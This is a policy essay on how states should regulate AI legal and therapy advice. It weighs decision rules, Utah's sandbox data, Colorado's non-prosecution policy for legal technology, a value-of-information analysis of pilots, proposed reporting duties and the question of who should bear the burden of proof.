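| Greatest expected net benefit | Rules matter through their effects on people. An analyst can add up gains and losses. A blocked benefit counts as much as an equal harm. | Choose the rule with the best expected total. |
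| Precaution | Some harms are irreversible. Nobody knows how likely they are. People can get a delayed benefit later. | Block the advice until someone shows that such harms are rare. |
| Priority to the worst off | Helping people matters more the worse off they are. People who can't get professional help are among the worst off. | Judge the rule mainly by what happens to them. |
| The right to choose | Adults may take risks with their own affairs. They understand what they are using. Other people bear little of the cost. | Require honest disclosure and allow the rest. |

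Peltzman and the UK government's appraisal manual use the first rule, though the manual lets officials give extra weight to poorer people. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, comes close to it. She has long argued that lawyers' control of their own market makes legal help too expensive for ordinary people, and that regulators should judge providers by results. Critics reject the premise that a blocked benefit counts as much as a harm, because a state seems more responsible for an injury it allowed than for help it never gave. That distinction would be convincing if the state were refusing to provide an assistant, but a ban takes away help that people would otherwise have.

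Precaution appeals to consumer advocates. In 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state officials to investigate chatbots posing as therapists. When Ralph Nader was asked at a Senate hearing whether drug companies and consumer groups put equal pressure on the FDA, he said the pressure from industry was a thousand times greater. If Nader was right, regulators will end up too lenient unless they lean towards caution.

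Precaution is a weaker reason to restrict AI advice when people can't get the delayed benefit later. A tenant who loses her home for lack of advice may never get it back, and untreated depression can kill. When allowing and restricting the advice could both cause irreversible harm, precaution alone can't settle the choice, and a regulator has to estimate which error is more likely or worse.

In 2023, the Utah Supreme Court gave priority to the worst off by requiring providers in its regulatory sandbox to show that they would reach underserved people. Rebecca Sandefur, a sociologist who studied everyday legal problems, has argued that the goal should be fair resolutions rather than more lawyers' services. On that view, a rule should be judged by the outcomes of people without lawyers.

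In the invented example, the 6,000 people the ban leaves without help lose $120 each, or $720,000, and the 2,000 who find better help gain $80 each, or $160,000, for a net cost of $560,000. At the break-even harm rate of 6.5 percent, the second group's gains equal the first group's losses, so someone who gives priority to people without alternatives would still oppose the ban. If a dollar to them counted as $2.46, the UK weight for people on half the median income, the break-even rate would rise to 7.8 percent.

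Deciding who is worst off is difficult, since the 300 people the assistant harms might also be in that group. Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, also warn that richer people may get well-designed tools while poorer people get inferior ones.

The economist Milton Friedman, who publicised Peltzman's findings, is the best-known defender of letting people choose. Lucian Pera, a lawyer who advises on legal ethics, similarly suggests that states exempt software by law from rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), according to ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. Texas did this after a UPL case against a company that sold legal forms. Its exemption requires only that a product carry a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

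Users learn from such a warning what a product is, but not how often it is wrong or what rule it has overlooked. Their freedom to choose also doesn't entitle them to impose costs on others, as Nippon Life says a former claimant did by filing more than 60 documents written by ChatGPT. The argument for letting users choose is strongest for private decisions, such as whether to see a lawyer about a will, and weakest for lawsuits.

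### Why Utah's complaints cannot settle the example

The unknown reporting rate matters far more than the choice of decision rule, which moves the example's break-even harm rate by only a few percentage points, from 3.25 percent if harms count double to 7.8 percent if people who have no other help get extra weight.

Utah's sandbox received nine harm-related complaints. Its harm rate would be 6.5 percent, the break-even rate, if about 1 in 550 harmed people complained. This counts each of the 76,216 services as a separate person: 9 ÷ (76,216 × 0.065) = 0.0018. Counting each client once gives about 1 in 220. Nobody knows whether the true reporting rate is above or below either figure, so we can't tell from the complaints whether the sandbox's harm rate is above or below break-even.

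### When it pays to find out first

The value of information is the expected gain from collecting more evidence before making a decision. It is zero if the evidence could not change the decision, for example when a regulator would keep a ban whatever a study found.

Suppose the regulator in the example knows only that the harm rate is either 3 percent, in which case a ban costs $560,000 a year, or 10 percent, in which case it saves $560,000 a year. The decision will cover three years, with 10,000 new users a year. For $100,000, the regulator can study the assistant in the first year and then choose the better rule for the remaining two years. It can run the study as a pilot limited to 1,000 people or while everyone has access.

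| Policy | Gain over a ban if 3% is the likelier rate (60% chance) | Gain over a ban if 10% is the likelier rate (60% chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban for three years | $0 | $0 |
| Open access, no study | $336,000 | −$336,000 |
| Pilot with 1,000 users, then decide | $583,000 | $337,000 |
| Open access with a study, then decide | $684,000 | $236,000 |

In the pilot in the last column, the 1,000 users lose an expected $11,200 in the first year. In the next two years, there is a 40 percent chance that the regulator can open access, for a gain of $1.12 million, which makes an expected gain of $448,000. Subtracting the $11,200 and the cost of the study leaves an expected net gain of about $337,000.

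The pilot beats both a permanent ban and unstudied open access in each column. But when the assistant is probably good, letting everyone use it while studying it is better still. A small pilot is the best choice when the assistant is probably harmful but might not be.

The example assumes that the study finds the true harm rate. With 1,000 users, about 30 would be harmed at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one, so chance would rarely make one rate look like the other. But the study must follow up with users and compare them with people who had no access. A pilot that only counts complaints provides very little information. Utah ran a pilot for years without this follow-up and comparison. Nick Stiles, who administers the state's appellate courts, said in an announcement by IAALS that the court collects data to regulate, not to study access to justice.

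Pilots are also too small to measure very rare harms such as suicides, so a pilot of a therapy chatbot would have to rely on expert review of risky conversations.

### Matching the evidence to the rule

The drug calculation also shows how sure a state should be before it restricts advice. A restriction is worth adopting when the chance that it is needed exceeds:

**cost if it turns out to be unnecessary ÷ (that cost + the saving if it is needed)**

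In the example, the ban costs as much at a 3 percent harm rate as it saves at 10 percent, so the state should be more than 50 percent sure of the higher rate before imposing the ban. Suppose instead that a disclosure rule costs $1 per user, but saves a net $20 per user if people are mistaking the assistant for a lawyer. The state needs to be only 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent, sure that they are, so weak evidence can justify a cheap rule like this one.

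| Rule | What people lose if the rule is a mistake | Evidence that should be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure, and a ban on impersonating professionals | Almost nothing | Tests showing that products make false claims |
| Duty to report data | Some small providers, who can't afford it | A plausible route to serious harm, and no existing data |
| Liability for careless design | Some features, and cautious answers in place of useful ones | Expert reviews that find errors which affordable changes would prevent |
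| Sandbox that admits only approved providers | Every product outside it | A harm rate that could plausibly exceed the break-even rate |
| Prohibition, or liability for every harmful answer | The advice itself, except for people who evade the rule | A comparison showing that users fare worse than they would with their likely alternatives |

Liability appears twice because its effect depends on how strict it is. Liability for every bad answer would push operators to close the service, which amounts to a ban. Courts could impose that result without a legislature weighing the evidence. Nippon Life claims in its complaint, quoted in EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026), that ChatGPT practises law by providing legal analysis, advice and research and by drafting documents. If the court agreed, almost any useful answer to a legal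 question could lead to a lawsuit.

Limiting assistants to general information also belongs near the bottom of the table. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of a traffic-ticket tool at the Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled after the court redesigned it to draw on each user's citation. A family law chatbot that couldn't see the facts of a case was right only 60 percent of the time, and the court didn't launch it. People plainly wanted answers about their own cases, though higher use doesn't prove that they benefited.

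By this standard, the evidence doesn't support an AI therapy ban that covers supervised tools such as Therabot. It better supports requiring humans to monitor such tools, since staff in Therabot's trial often had to step in.

### Colorado's middle course

In September 2025 Colorado became the first state to announce when it would not enforce its unauthorized practice of law (UPL) rules against legal technology. The Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which disciplines lawyers and enforces the UPL rules for the state's supreme court, issued the policy. A subcommittee developed it over a year and a half, meeting about once a month.

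The office will generally leave a provider alone if it meets these conditions. A lawyer must supervise the work or check its quality. The provider must disclose that it isn't a lawyer, explain its privacy practices and get users to acknowledge both. It must also refund fees for work it doesn't finish, warn users when they risk losing legal rights, and take reasonable steps against invented cases and other errors.

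The policy excludes matters that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, and matters involving a child's safety or a parent's custody. Bednarz and colleagues report that a minority of the subcommittee opposed these exclusions because so many people in such cases have no help, and because it thought the other conditions protected users well enough. The majority supported the exclusions as a precaution.

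The policy offers limited protection because it doesn't change the law, a later regulator can withdraw it, and it is no defence if a user sues. It works in Colorado partly because the state enforces UPL only through civil proceedings. In Utah, where prosecutors can bring charges and clients can sue, the same promise from a bar regulator would offer much less protection. In September 2026 the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) still warned that such services could amount to unauthorized practice, and said the office weighs actual and potential harm to consumers when deciding whether to act.

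The policy fits general assistants badly, because no lawyer supervises ChatGPT's answers to Colorado tenants. Some participants in workshops that IAALS ran with Duke University's law school said that regulators who won't pursue OpenAI, Google or Anthropic shouldn't pursue smaller providers either. They have a point, because a regulator that enforces its conditions only against small legal tools will push users towards general assistants that meet none of them.

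The workshops led to the toolkit by Bednarz and colleagues, published in September 2026 to help other states write such policies. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, the page that introduces the toolkit, argues that regulators can adopt a policy quickly and adjust it as the technology changes, whereas changing the rules takes years. Bednarz and colleagues distinguish between UPL's role in protecting clients and two side effects, shielding lawyers from competition and scaring off innovators. They also report that many UPL disputes begin with a complaint from a lawyer rather than a harmed client.

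Bednarz and colleagues have a weaker case for treating legal tools more leniently than general assistants. They say that legal tools often have a narrow scope, involve lawyers and refer hard cases elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect better answers, but the researchers cite no trial comparing the two kinds of product with the same users.

### What data the policy collects

Bednarz and colleagues list 12 components of Colorado's policy, and none is a duty to report data. They also propose 16 components for other states to choose from, including insurance and a right to correct mistakes, but no reporting duty or review date. One of their principles is that providers should regularly test their tools for errors, but it does not call for reporting the results to the regulator. They acknowledge that a sandbox collects outcome data from its participants, whereas a non-prosecution policy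 relies on volunteers, outside researchers and complaints for that data.

This is in tension with the case for the policy. Jessica Yates, who heads the Colorado office, told the ABA Journal that the policy will initially run for three years so the state can evaluate whether it encourages innovation and benefits consumers. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* presents such policies as a way to experiment and gather data. But in September 2028 the evaluators could have a list of complaints and no record of how many people used the tools.

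Bednarz and colleagues concede that evidence on consumers' outcomes is limited, but suggest that the gains from reform might outweigh the documented harm. Utah's experience shows that documented harm can be a poor measure of actual harm, because harm goes undocumented when nobody looks for it.

Reporting duties do cost money. Many bar regulators don't have the staff to run a sandbox, and a small charity might drop its eviction tool rather than file monthly reports. These are good reasons to require very little data, but they don't justify requiring none.

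### A short dataset and a review date

A state could ask providers for six items, each of which supplies an input to the loss formula:

| Item | What it supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Number of users, by topic, every three months | Users (N) |
| Date of each major change to the product | Whether older results still apply |
| 300 random conversations a year for outside lawyers to read | Share of answers that are harmful |
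| Contact with 500 random users three months later, with their consent | Gains, harms and how problems ended |
| What those users tried before, and what they would otherwise have done | The alternatives |
| Complaints, lawsuits and known harm, including harm to opponents | Third-party harm, and a check on the reporting rate |

Reading the conversations would cost $30,000 at Utah's audit price. If interviews cost $100 each, 500 of them would bring the total to $80,000. That is $8 a user for a tool with 10,000 users and $80 for one with 1,000, so the state should pay to evaluate small tools or evaluate several together. With 500 interviews, a harm rate of 3 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, small enough to distinguish it from 6.5 percent.

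Without a comparison group, the interviews wouldn't show what the tool caused. A provider could create one by randomly choosing who gets the tool or a new feature first.

Regulators need a different arrangement for general assistants, because the operators may not know which users have legal problems or which state they live in. A regulator could ask the largest operators for an estimate from a random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed. It could also recruit its own panel of users for the interviews.

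The state should review a policy two years after it starts and publish its estimate of gains and losses before the review. Three years is a long time for AI, and Utah's final evaluation will come only after its seven-year pilot ends. Restrictions and permissions should both lapse at the review unless the state gives reasons for renewing them. Frequent reviews make it harder for providers to plan and give lobbyists on both sides a regular chance to seek changes. A guaranteed period to wind down a service could reduce that uncertainty for providers.

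### Who should bear the burden of proof

For most AI advice, evidence about outcomes doesn't exist yet, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

One argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that officials notice the harm from what they allow more than the benefits lost from what they restrict. An FDA commissioner said in the 1970s that he couldn't find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, though hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. A regulator under such pressure will restrict too much unless something forces it to count the benefits. *Johnson v. Avery* (1969) also offers a loose legal precedent. The US Supreme Court struck down a prison's ban on inmates helping each other with legal papers because the state offered no reasonable alternative. The case concerned prisoners' access to the courts and doesn't give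 anyone a right to an AI lawyer, but its reasoning also fits a tenant who can't get legal aid.

There is also some historical support. Bednarz and colleagues cite research by the Stanford law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone on American auto clubs, which handled tens of thousands of legal claims for their members until bar associations forced them to stop during the Depression. Nobody had documented harm to the members, and nobody seems to have measured how they fared afterward.

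The case for putting the burden of proof on operators is that they have the data. A state bar can't see conversations on a company's servers, and if a company could win by not knowing about harm, it would have no reason to study its users. The people at risk also can't judge the advice. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel says that rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) exist to protect the public. A regulator that must prove harm before acting can act only after someone has been hurt.

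Both sides are partly right about who should bear the burden of proof. The operator should have to produce the evidence, because it can do so most cheaply. The state should then have to use that evidence to show that a ban would leave people better off than milder rules would. If a large operator refuses to supply the data, the state can reasonably assume the data are unfavorable and restrict the product.

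The case is harder when advice could lead someone to lose a child, their freedom or their life, and the operator should then have to show that the advice is reasonably safe before offering it. That exception will leave some parents without help in custody cases, as Colorado's minority feared. A state could reduce this harm by allowing supervised trials in those areas, starting with people whom legal aid offices have already turned away.
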